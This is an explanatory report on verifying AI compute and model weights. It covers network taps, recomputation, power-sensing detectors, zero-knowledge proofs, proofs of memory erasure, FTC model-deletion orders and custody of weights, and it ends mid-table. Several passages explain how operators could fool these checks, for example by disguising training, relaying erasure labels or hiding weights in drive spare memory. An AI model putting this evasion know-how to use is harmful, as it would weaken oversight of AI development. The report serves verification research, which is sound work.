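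Permitted training is harder to record than inference. When a pod only serves users, the fast exchanges between its chips stay inside the pod, so a tap at its boundary records little more than prompts, answers and file transfers. In a training run, those exchanges span the whole cluster, so the verifier has to either draw the boundary around the cluster or tap its fastest internal links. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on such links would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record only a sample.

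A verifier can check a training run by recomputing only part of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further) and can't watch the work. The company commits to hashes of the data passing between blocks of the model's layers. The customer then picks a block and a training step, and secure hardware recomputes only that part.

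An operator might assemble a false record of how a model was trained from pieces that each recompute correctly, so the record would pass spot checks. To make this harder, Baker and colleagues suggest that the starting weights and the order of the training data should be verifiably random, and that the verifier should test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was most recently trained on. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defenses. A random order also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training.

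### Making hidden training slow

Hidden training inside a pod can finish before it sends anything through a tap, so several supporting measures aim to slow it down or reveal it earlier.

Plan A would remove the fast network between racks and leave only a slower one for prompts and answers. Text takes up little space, so a rack serving a chatbot probably needs only a few megabytes a second, and a limit of 10 megabytes a second (MB/s) would hardly affect it. In ordinary training, racks exchange an adjustment for every weight at each step. For a trillion-parameter model, that is about a terabyte per step, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 MB/s, and an ordinary run needs many thousands of steps. The limit is also about 1/300 of the 25 gigabits a second at which Scher and colleagues would treat separate machines as one cluster.

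The main objection to the communication limit is that training can work with much less communication. Published methods compress the adjustments more than a hundredfold and send them only every few dozen steps. With these methods and steps of about ten seconds, a rack might spend 45 minutes sending the results of five minutes' work, which would make training roughly ten times slower but still possible. Nobody has shown that these methods work across the thousands of racks a leading model would need, and they may lose quality at that scale. Better methods would weaken the limit further, so verifiers would have to revise it or combine it with regular memory wipes, which would keep a rack from building up progress between transfers.

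The limit also restricts legitimate work, because a model that produces video, or monitors a screen while it operates a computer, needs far more than 10 MB/s. A link fast enough for video would also be fast enough to carry training data.

### Tests on the chips

A verifier can also set a chip a puzzle and time the answer, since a chip that is busy with something else will respond late. Monfared and colleagues tried four kinds of test:

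- A search through many hashes shows how much of the chip's parallel capacity is available.
- A chain of calculations that must run in order shows whether the chip worked without interruption.
- Large matrix multiplications occupy the circuits that do most AI work.
- A memory test shows whether data sit in the chip's own fast memory or somewhere slower.

The researchers present these tests as indicators of use and do not claim that they withstand a determined cheater. They also consume considerable power, especially the hash searches.

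Cankaya suggests asking for random pieces of the data that the operator says is in memory. A server's own memory responds in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another machine adds one or two microseconds. In principle a verifier could measure the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from its neighbor's.

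Power sensors have produced the best measurements so far. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier studies trained software on examples of permitted and forbidden work. That software identified training with 97% to 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% when the training was disguised in some ways that the examples did not include. Kimpson instead used only recordings of permitted work to build a detector that flags anything unfamiliar.

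The new detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a large cluster would produce thousands of false alarms a day.

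The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator contaminates that recording, the detector can miss hidden training. Testing the detector on known training exposes some of these failures, but not all, so the verifier would need to supervise the recording closely. Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test against an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector.

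A meter for a whole building is easier to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which about once a second power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results. In simulations with a meter that took two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

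With that disguise, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result in small-scale training tests, so 10,000 hidden chips would do the work of roughly 2,700 to 5,200. These results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. Other kinds of computing can also produce the regular rhythm that the meter detects.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

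A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An operator could use one to prove that a recorded answer came from running the committed weights on a recorded prompt. The verifier would check the proof without seeing the weights, so the operator would not have to load them onto a rival's computer in a sealed room.

Producing the proof takes a great deal of computing. *Sable* (2026) reports that earlier systems could prove an inference by a model of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. One of them, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens, according to Cankaya. Running the pass takes well under a second, so the proof takes more than a thousand times as long.

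Sampling makes even that amount of computation look manageable. An A100 can produce about 108 such proofs a day, so 100 of them, or 0.05% of the 200,000-chip fleet, could produce roughly 11,000 and support a limit near 0.03%. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, which would require 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet. That estimate extrapolates from much smaller models. Real requests can also be far longer than 2,048 tokens, particularly when a model works as an agent, and a proof has to cover the whole input.

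Besides requiring a lot of computation, these proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so the proved answer can differ slightly from the one the customer received. Running Cankaya's emulator inside a proof would remove this difference, but nobody knows how to do it efficiently. Standard proof systems hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture, which a company may want to keep secret. *Seal, Then Sample* extends sampled proofs to models of up to 70 billion parameters, still well below the trillion-parameter scale.

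### What the verifier could learn

Operators have good reason to worry about a rival's computer handling their weights and their customers' messages, even in a sealed room. Cankaya accepts that the system must leak practically nothing to the verifier. The design would output only a verdict, and would use enclosures, filters and deliberate noise to suppress stray radio, sound and power-line signals.

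Cankaya thinks limiting hidden channels to less than a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. The limit would also make it hard for an operator to smuggle out a model it had trained in secret. But one kilobit a second is about ten megabytes a day, which is plenty for a description of a new training method or a large number of private messages. The limit therefore does little to protect ideas, and the sealed room needs much stricter shielding than the rest of the building. This is practical because the room might hold only three racks.

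A device rigged to leak information could also do so one bit at a time by failing, since the absence of a verdict is a signal. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

### Deciding what counts as training

Even after rerunning a program exactly, the verifier must still decide whether it was training. An approved list avoids most of this difficulty. If operators may run only listed weights with listed software, any other program breaks the rule, whatever its purpose. Cankaya considers this kind of check unambiguous. Judging whether an approved model is doing something forbidden, such as running a covert influence campaign, is harder because somebody has to read and interpret the output. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors inside the sealed room, but they would have to resist text written to manipulate them.

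Even if monitored chips run only work on an approved list, the output could be used to train a model elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer uses the best ones to adjust its weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, because models now gain ability from extra computing during use and fine-tuning is becoming more powerful. A ban on training alone would rely on this blurring distinction, and the paper adds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

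### Pilots and paper designs in late 2026

| Part of the system | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Network taps with recomputation | Amodo was building a pilot on one rack of H200s |
| Several checks combined on a working cluster | Lucid Computing was setting up a testbed with 16 H100s |
| Exact recomputation across chip types | Software demonstration on a small model |
| Power sensing | Measurements on one chip; simulations for a whole building |
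| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working research systems, too costly for routine use on large models |
| Sealed room with three independent computers | Design on paper |
| Link limits as a check on training | Proposal, with no published test at large scale |

Amodo is a hardware engineering company that also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical method for checking a model's answers despite small rounding differences. The pilot tests the main steps of Cankaya's design but does not yet require an exact match. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, tap design and power analysis.

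Lucid Computing, a startup, has given more attention to attacks. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed whose first version adds monitoring to two servers of eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real work on its cluster. The testbed checks claims about where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute's security team decides how to attack the system without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be published even if they are embarrassing. The project is due to last 18 months.

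Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. If that error held across a cluster of 10,000 H100s, it could conceal the work of 1,000 chips, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks at a third of their rated speed. A treaty with a limit that low would need the other checks as well. Lucid calls the project "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. Its separate facility for trying out power, network and physical checks has only one cabinet and no training network, according to Lucid Computing's *ai infra field guide*.

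Lucid also relays grades from Amodo's status report on the whole field. The algorithms have made significant progress, but work is behind schedule on securing the recomputation servers, reporting results, and confirming that taps are correctly installed. Attack testing of recomputation had not started. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has yet built enough of the system to measure its full cost.

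## Checking that weights have been deleted or handed over

Chip monitoring limits what a developer can train or run from now on, but it does nothing about the models the developer already has. A developer can declare that it has deleted the weights of one of those models or passed them to a custodian. The closest precedents are privacy cases in which companies had to delete personal data and the models built from it, and the proof was usually a signed statement.

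### Facebook's certificates

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, launched a Facebook app that collected data about the people who took its survey and their friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. When *The Guardian* reported this in December 2015, Facebook removed the app and demanded that everyone who had received the data destroy it and certify that they had. Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and a former employee named Christopher Wylie all sent certificates. Wylie later said he had only needed to tick a box, sign the form and send it back.

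In March 2018 *The New York Times* and *The Observer* reported that copies still existed, and the *Times* had seen some of the raw data. Facebook eventually estimated that up to 87 million users were affected. Cambridge Analytica insisted that it had deleted everything. Facebook sent forensic examiners to the firm's London office, but Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asked them to leave so that it could do its own search. A month later Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook had considered the case closed once Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted the data, and that this had been a mistake.

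An examination in 2016 might have found a leftover copy, and it would have been much easier then because people had had two fewer years to move files. But it could not have shown that the certificates were true, because someone could have kept a copy on a laptop even if the server in London held none.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took up the case against Cambridge Analytica itself. The company had filed for bankruptcy and, according to the FTC's opinion, never opposed the agency's motion for a ruling. The FTC's *Final Order*, issued in November 2019, told it to delete the Facebook data and any work product that came from the data in whole or in part, "including any algorithms or equations". This was the first time the agency had ordered a company to delete models as well as data. Later orders used similar terms:

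| Company | What it had to delete besides the data | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Work product derived from the Facebook data | 10 days | Sworn statement, and a sworn list of everyone who had received the data |
| Everalbum, a photo storage app (2021) | Models or algorithms developed from users' biometric data | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its children's app Kurbo (2022) | Models or algorithms developed from children's data | 90 days | Sworn statement |
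| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (settled in 2023) | Data, models and algorithms derived from facial recognition images | 45 days | Sworn statement, and any replies from outside recipients |

All four companies had to swear under penalty of perjury, but none of the four deletion clauses requires an outsider to examine the company's machines. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum lets the agency demand further sworn reports and company records within ten days, and interview anyone at the company who agrees. The Cambridge Analytica order went further and gave the agency access to computer equipment and passwords. FTC staff could decide whether to use these powers. By January 2025 the agency had put similar deletion terms into at least ten orders. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces each of them and mentions no case in which anybody tested whether a model had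 been deleted.

The FTC had required more of Facebook. Its July 2019 settlement with the company required an outside assessor to check Facebook's privacy program every two years. The assessor had to do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and could not rely mainly on what Facebook's management said (FTC, 2019). Rite Aid also had to hire outside assessors, but according to the FTC's announcement their job was to assess its information security program. Rite Aid's chief executive would certify each year that the company was complying with the order as a whole.

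The orders also leave the company to work out which models they cover. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum had combined millions of faces from its users' photos with faces from public datasets to make four new training sets. To find out which models had learned from users' photos, a verifier would have to consult the company's own records of which set it had used to train each model. Testing the models a company keeps can help a little. Wilf-Townsend cites researchers who extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text, word for word, from ChatGPT. If a remaining model could reproduce data the company claimed to have deleted, that would show the claim was false. Failure to reproduce any would prove little, since models memorize only a small part of their training data.

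Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) gives the definition in the WW order, which covers models developed "in whole or in part" from the children's data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and objects that it can be grossly disproportionate, since one unlawful photo among millions would require deleting the whole model, even if the photo had contributed nothing to it. The rule's severity also gives a company a strong reason to keep a copy, and the only safeguard against this is a sworn statement. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train, and a copy of such a model would fit on a few hundred dollars' worth of disks.

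Some orders had gaps. A 2023 order required the camera company Ring to delete affected models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Rite Aid did the most to pursue copies held elsewhere. Within 60 days, Rite Aid had to identify everyone to whom it had given images or models, tell them to delete the material, demand written confirmation, and forward the replies to the FTC. But the order excluded government entities, so Rite Aid didn't have to pursue any copies it had given to the police. If a recipient ignored the letter, the FTC would have known whom to follow up with but would have had no proof of whether the material had been deleted.

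Companies sometimes claim to have removed data from a model without deleting the model, a process researchers call machine unlearning. Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough for legal compliance. When one person asks a company to erase their data, privacy teams delete the source records and leave them out of future training, but don't retrain models that have already learned from them. A verifier can audit whether the records were left out of later training. If a company instead declares that a dangerous ability is gone from a set of weights, the verifier should treat the weights as still existing.

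### Deletion after the FTC's change of course

In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. The terms listed in the FTC's announcement forbid OkCupid and its affiliate from misrepresenting how they handle data, but do not require deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that deleting data and algorithms was seen as one of "the more extreme measures", but was still available.

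The FTC had not accused Clarifai of anything, but the company certified to it on April 7 that it had deleted the photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Nine days later it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. The phrase "any models" doesn't give a number, so nobody could compare the claim with a list. The assurance about third parties covered the photos but not the models, and The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive through licensing or in models derived from them.

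The US government had begun to turn against strict FTC orders on AI before the OkCupid settlement. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. The FTC has already canceled a 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. Private plaintiffs may take over from the FTC in seeking the deletion of models. *The New York Times* has asked a court to order OpenAI to destroy models trained on its articles, but no court had ruled on whether to grant this remedy when Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025.

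The largest copyright settlement so far did not require the deletion of any models. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, although several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The company must destroy the pirated files and all copies of them, unless the law requires it to preserve them. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, it must do so within 30 days after final judgment and certify the destruction in writing. The Authors Guild reports that Anthropic has also stated that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any model it released commercially, which explains why it did not have to delete any released model. Checking that statement would mean comparing the book files with the company's training records, which becomes much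 harder once the files are destroyed. A verifier who expects to need this comparison should take fingerprints of the files before then.

### Filling the memory

For a single machine, a verifier can replace the sworn statement with a test called proof of secure erasure. The verifier makes the machine fill its memory with random data that the verifier chooses, then return pieces of it on request. Random data can't be compressed, so a 100-gigabyte memory that holds 100 gigabytes of the verifier's data has no room for anything else. The test doesn't search the machine for weights, because the owner controls the software that would do the searching.

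Amodo, the engineering company that is also building a pilot of network taps, tried this in 2026, and samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports the results. To avoid sending all the random data over the network, Amodo sends only a short random seed and has the machine compute the rest of the data from it. A rack of Nvidia's latest servers has about 500 terabytes of memory and storage to fill, and sending that much data over a typical link of 400 gigabits per second would take two to three hours.

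Generating the data on the machine makes it possible to cheat. Suppose the value for each location were simply a hash of the seed and the location's number. A cheater could throw the values away, keep the weights in the space, and recompute any value with a single hash when the verifier asked for it. Each value must therefore depend on many others. Amodo uses a scheme by Bursuc and colleagues, in which every value, called a label, is a hash that includes earlier labels:

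**label of n = H(n, labels of n's parents)**

Here H is the hash function, and the parents of location n are the earlier locations that feed into it. Nobody can compute a label without first computing every label upstream of it. Labels near the start can be recomputed quickly, so the machine uses them only to compute later labels and then overwrites them. It keeps only the labels that take a long time to recompute.

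The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and sets a time limit on each answer. Let q be the number of hashes a cheater can compute before the limit, and γ (gamma) the smallest number needed to rebuild a label that the cheater has discarded. The test is secure if

**q < γ**

On Amodo's server, the main processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second. Amodo assumed a time limit of one millisecond, so q, the number of hashes a cheater could compute in that time, is 40,900. The scheme requires γ, the number of hashes needed to rebuild a missing label, to be a power of two, and the next one above q is 65,536. A cheater would need about 1.6 milliseconds to rebuild a label, so the answer would arrive late.

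A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin, because a cheater might have a faster processor than the one declared. The verifier can widen the margin by shortening the time limit. Amodo considers one millisecond a safe overestimate of how long an honest reply takes, since reading from memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond and data center switches add only microseconds. A limit of a tenth of a millisecond would let the cheater compute only 4,090 hashes, raising the margin to 16. Amodo also used different hash functions for the AI chips and the main processor, partly so that neither could quickly rebuild the other's labels.

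Time limits alone don't stop a machine from using a second computer nearby. A reply from the next building would arrive well within a millisecond, so a computer there could store the labels and send them back while the first one kept the weights. Amodo says every device in the system has to be wiped at the same time, because otherwise the party could move the weights from a disk that is waiting its turn to one that has finished. An inspector on site could also unplug the network cables, leaving only a link to the verifier.

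The verifier can calculate how many questions to ask in the same way as how many chips to sample from a registry. If a cheater kept a one-terabyte model on a machine with 15 terabytes of storage, one location in 15 would lack the right label, and 44 random questions would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one such location. To catch a single hidden gigabyte, the verifier would need about 45,000 questions. These would take less than a minute to ask one after another at a millisecond each. Working out the right answers is slower, but the verifier can do that in advance or while the machine is filling.

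### Forty-three minutes, or a day

The scaffolding makes the fill slow. Filling 130 gibibytes of memory (about 140 gigabytes) takes 4.4 billion labels, but the machine has to compute 9.1 trillion to get them, which would take about 61 hours at Amodo's measured speed. Splitting the memory into many chunks, each with its own smaller set of labels, greatly reduces the work, and the test stays secure as long as q is below γ in every chunk. Amodo estimates that filling the memory of a GB200 compute tray, one of the servers in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, would take 43 minutes this way. It scaled that figure up from measurements on a server with H200s and did not wipe a GB200. It had already corrected its first published times, which had left out part of the security requirement.

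Disks are much slower. Amodo filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gibibytes, because such drives use a small part of their capacity as a fast buffer. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. Filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once may shorten that.

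How much this matters depends on the purpose of the wipe. Amodo wants wipes that an operator can repeat often, so that a monitored cluster can't accumulate progress on a hidden training run, and a day of downtime each time would make that impractical. A party that is giving up a model for good has to wipe only once and can accept a day of downtime. It could also remove the disks, which are a small part of the price of an AI server, and let an inspector watch them being shredded. That would leave only the 43 minutes.

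Shredding a solid-state drive also rules out weights hidden in its spare memory, which the test can't do. These drives contain more memory than their advertised capacity, typically by 7% or more, which the drive's controller uses to replace worn-out sections. On 15 terabytes that comes to about one terabyte, the size of the model in question. Hiding weights there would require altering the software inside the drive, which is difficult but possible for a state. More generally, the test shows that a certain number of bytes hold the verifier's data, so the verifier has to know how many bytes the machine has. Somebody must open the server and look for drives that aren't on the parts list.

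Even when a machine runs the wiping program as intended, some memory can't be wiped, because the program can't overwrite itself or the operating system, drivers and working space it needs. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer with two gigabytes of memory, Amodo wiped more than 1,900 megabytes along with the attached disk. Amodo aims to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped on a large server, but still has to find out how much the drivers for the AI chips will add to the unwiped memory. It has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

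A one-terabyte model won't fit in a gibibyte, which is about 0.1% of its size. But a gibibyte could hold a separate small model with a billion parameters, the source code for training a large one, or a 32-byte encryption key that could unlock a copy of the weights kept elsewhere.

### Copies elsewhere, and training again

Passing shows that the memory under test held only the verifier's data during the questioning. It doesn't show that the machine ever held the weights, and the owner can later reload them from another copy. The verifier can guard against reloading by sealing or monitoring the machine. Finding other copies is harder because they could be in so many places.

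A developer that serves a one-terabyte model on 10,000 H100s, using sixteen per copy, has about 625 copies in the chips' memory alone. It also has the master file, backups, and checkpoints saved during training. A checkpoint from the last days of training may work almost as well as the final model, but it has a different fingerprint, so a search for the declared file would miss it. The same goes for compressed versions and versions the developer trained further for a particular customer. Cloud providers that host the model also have copies, and government testers may too.

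The verifier can build a list of these places from access logs, storage inventories, interviews and records of traffic leaving the site. The list makes it more likely that the party has deleted every copy, for the same reasons that it does for chips. It gives less certainty than the memory test, because a single employee could keep a copy on a pocket drive, which would make the declaration false.

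A party that has deleted every copy of a model can train it again if it kept the data and the code. Repeating DeepSeek's V3 run, for instance, would need no new research and would cost about $5.6 million by DeepSeek's own estimate, or less in later years as algorithms improve. The new weights would be slightly different but have much the same abilities. Other models built with the help of a deleted model can also remain in use. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a face analysis system trained on artificial images, which were generated with the help of models trained on real photos. An order to delete only those earlier models would have left the face analysis system running.

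Retraining a deleted model requires chips, so the checks on chips matter here too. By its declared figures, the V3 run used more than three times the compute limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A state that deleted such a model under that treaty could repeat the run only by getting around the chip registry and the workload checks. Where nobody monitors the chips, deletion alone delays a state only for as long as the training takes, which was 57 days for V3. The verifier could also ask for the training data and code, but developers reuse both for their other models and would resist giving them up.

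### Proving that a file still exists

Checking that a party still has a file is far easier than checking that it has deleted every copy. The party only needs to prove it has one copy, and it can do so without handing the file over. Cryptographers call this proof of retention, or proof of retrievability.

In a simple test of whether a party holds a one-terabyte file, the party divides the file into about a million one-megabyte blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this for 20 rounds, until a single 32-byte fingerprint remains, which the verifier keeps. Later the verifier names some blocks at random, and the party returns each one with the 20 neighboring hashes (640 bytes) needed to recompute the fingerprint. Keeping only the fingerprint doesn't help a cheater, who can't predict which blocks the verifier will name. If 1% of the file is missing, requesting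 300 blocks gives the verifier a 95% chance of noticing. More elaborate schemes avoid showing the blocks themselves, and add redundancy so that the party can rebuild the file even if a small part is lost.

Proofs that a developer still holds a file would already be useful. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and outsiders currently have no way to tell whether it is doing so. Storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, so regular proofs would be cheap. They would show that the company had kept the file it registered, but not that the file was the model the public had used, because a company could register a terabyte of zeros. An auditor would have to examine the file once, at registration, and confirm that it behaved like the released model.

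Proof of retention can't be used to prove deletion, because a party that still has the file can fail on purpose. The verifier learns something only if the party succeeds, which would show that a declaration of deletion was false, and a party that was cheating would not choose to succeed.

### Destroying the key

A developer that encrypts its weights from the beginning can delete them later without hunting for every backup. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy, including any that nobody remembers making, unreadable to anyone who can't break the cipher. NIST, the US standards agency, accepts destroying the key as a way of erasing storage devices, but warns against relying on it if the device held the data unencrypted beforehand or if somebody may have backed up the key.

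Those two conditions are also hard to verify. A 32-byte key fits on a slip of paper, so it is much easier to hide than a one-terabyte file. The usual protection is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates the key internally and never releases it. An inspector can watch staff shred the module, but this confirms that the key is gone only if the inspector trusts the module's design and knows that no second module holds the same key. Both sides would therefore want to examine the modules before the developer uses them.

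The verifier gets a stronger guarantee by holding part of the key from the start. The key can be a combination of two random numbers, one from each side, where either number alone reveals nothing about it. Once the verifier destroys its number, nobody can reconstruct the key, even if the developer dishonestly keeps everything it has. This works only if the developer was prevented from seeing the whole key earlier, for instance by combining the two numbers only inside a sealed module.

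The weights themselves are a weaker point, because chips have to decrypt them before they can run the model. Each of the 625 copies in the earlier example sits unencrypted in chip memory while the model is in service, and a dishonest operator could save one. Key destruction therefore works well with a memory wipe. The wipe removes the unencrypted copies from the servers' memory in under an hour, and destroying the key makes the encrypted copies on the disks unreadable, so the day-long wipe becomes unnecessary. The flaw in this combination is that files encrypted with different keys all look like random noise, so an inspector who finds an encrypted terabyte on a disk can't tell by looking whether the destroyed key or a secret second one would open it. To check, the inspector can have the party decrypt random samples of each file before the key is destroyed. Any file that the declared key doesn't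 open should be wiped or shredded.

### Handing weights to a custodian

A party may prefer to hand its weights to somebody else rather than delete them. If the weights are deleted and a dispute later arises about what the model could do, nobody can test it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors study checkpoints, so the checkpoints would have to be kept. The party might also find custody easier to agree to if it hopes to get the weights back when the rules change.

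Two FTC orders allow for data that a company cannot delete right away. The Cambridge Analytica order set a ten-day deadline for deletion, but for any data the Information Commissioner's Office still held, the ten days would start only when the data was returned. The Everalbum order lets the company keep material it must preserve as evidence, but the company has to describe in its sworn statement exactly what it kept and which law required it. A verifier should require the same details, because "deleted, except where legally required" could otherwise cover almost anything.

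A custodian has to make sure that it has received the real model. A matching fingerprint isn't enough, because the party may have deposited a decoy's fingerprint. The custodian should run the weights and compare the answers with ones that the party's public service gave before the handover. If network taps had recorded hashes of those answers, and the exact recomputation that Cankaya has demonstrated on a small model worked on large ones, the custodian could look for an exact match. Once the file is in storage, the custodian can use proof of retention to show both sides that it still has the file.

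Custody also creates another copy that could be stolen. The party can reduce that risk by giving the custodian encrypted weights and keeping the key, or by splitting the key between the custodian and the verifier, so that nobody can run the model alone. Rival states could split a model in a similar way, each storing a file that is useless without the other's. Either state could then destroy the model by deleting its share, as long as no complete copy existed elsewhere.

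Every form of surrender depends on that last condition, and the list that the verifier needs is different for each:

| Declaration | What the verifier can confirm directly | What the list of copies must cover |
|---|---|---|
| The party has wiped a machine | The memory holds the verifier's data | Every other machine, disk and backup with the weights or a version made from them |
| The party has destroyed the key | The module is in pieces, or the verifier has destroyed its own share | Every copy of the key, and every copy of the weights that the key didn't encrypt |
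| A custodian has the weights | The custodian's file behaves like the declared model | Every copy except the custodian's |
| The party still has the weights | The file matches its fingerprint | Nothing, since one copy is enough |

For the first three, the party has to write the list itself, and the list will be most accurate if the party starts it when training begins. A developer that encrypted every checkpoint as it was saved, logged each decryption and gave the verifier a daily fingerprint of the log could later account for most of its copies. Even an honest developer probably couldn't reconstruct the list after three years of ordinary use. Clarifai made its declaration twelve years after it received the photos.

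## Checking that weights have been kept from others

A developer may declare that it is withholding a model's weights. This can mean that the public can't use the model, that no copy of the weights has left the developer, or that the developer has no undeclared models. Outsiders can test the first claim in a few minutes, but the result tells them little about the other two, because a model can be closed to the public while copies of its weights circulate and the developer runs a stronger, undeclared model.

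### Whether the public can use the model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Axios reported, according to Daily Sabah, that officials contacted the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

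Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. The group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

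Any customer could easily confirm that public access had ended by sending Fable 5 a request and seeing it fail. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A careful verifier would also have tested the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services that offered Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to record when their access stopped and to check whether a vendor could still be sending their requests to a suspended model, and a verifier could use those records too.

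Private access is harder to check. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a failed public request doesn't show what they could still use. In April, Fortune (2026) had relayed a report that an unauthorized group had been using Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies, continuously since its release. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems. A security executive told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Testing only Anthropic's public service would have missed the group, so a verifier also needs the access logs of every partner and vendor.

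None of this showed where the weights were, and Anthropic did not mention their location in either announcement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the list of Anthropic's commitments that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave when the controls ended. The list covers security risks, release standards and reports of malicious activity. For nearly three weeks, outsiders could tell that the public had lost access to Fable 5, but not how many copies of its weights existed or who held them.

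### Whether a copy has left

The declaration first has to define what it means for weights to leave. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep weights on machines that cloud companies own. A checkable declaration would list the sites and machines allowed to hold the weights, and a copy anywhere else would make the declaration false.

A verifier can then limit how fast data leaves the listed sites. The time a thief needs to copy the weights out is the file size divided by the link's speed. The table gives that time for a one-terabyte model and the number of chatbot answers the same link could carry, assuming each answer is 500 tokens (about two kilobytes).

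| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to send one terabyte | Answers the link could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 62,500 per second |
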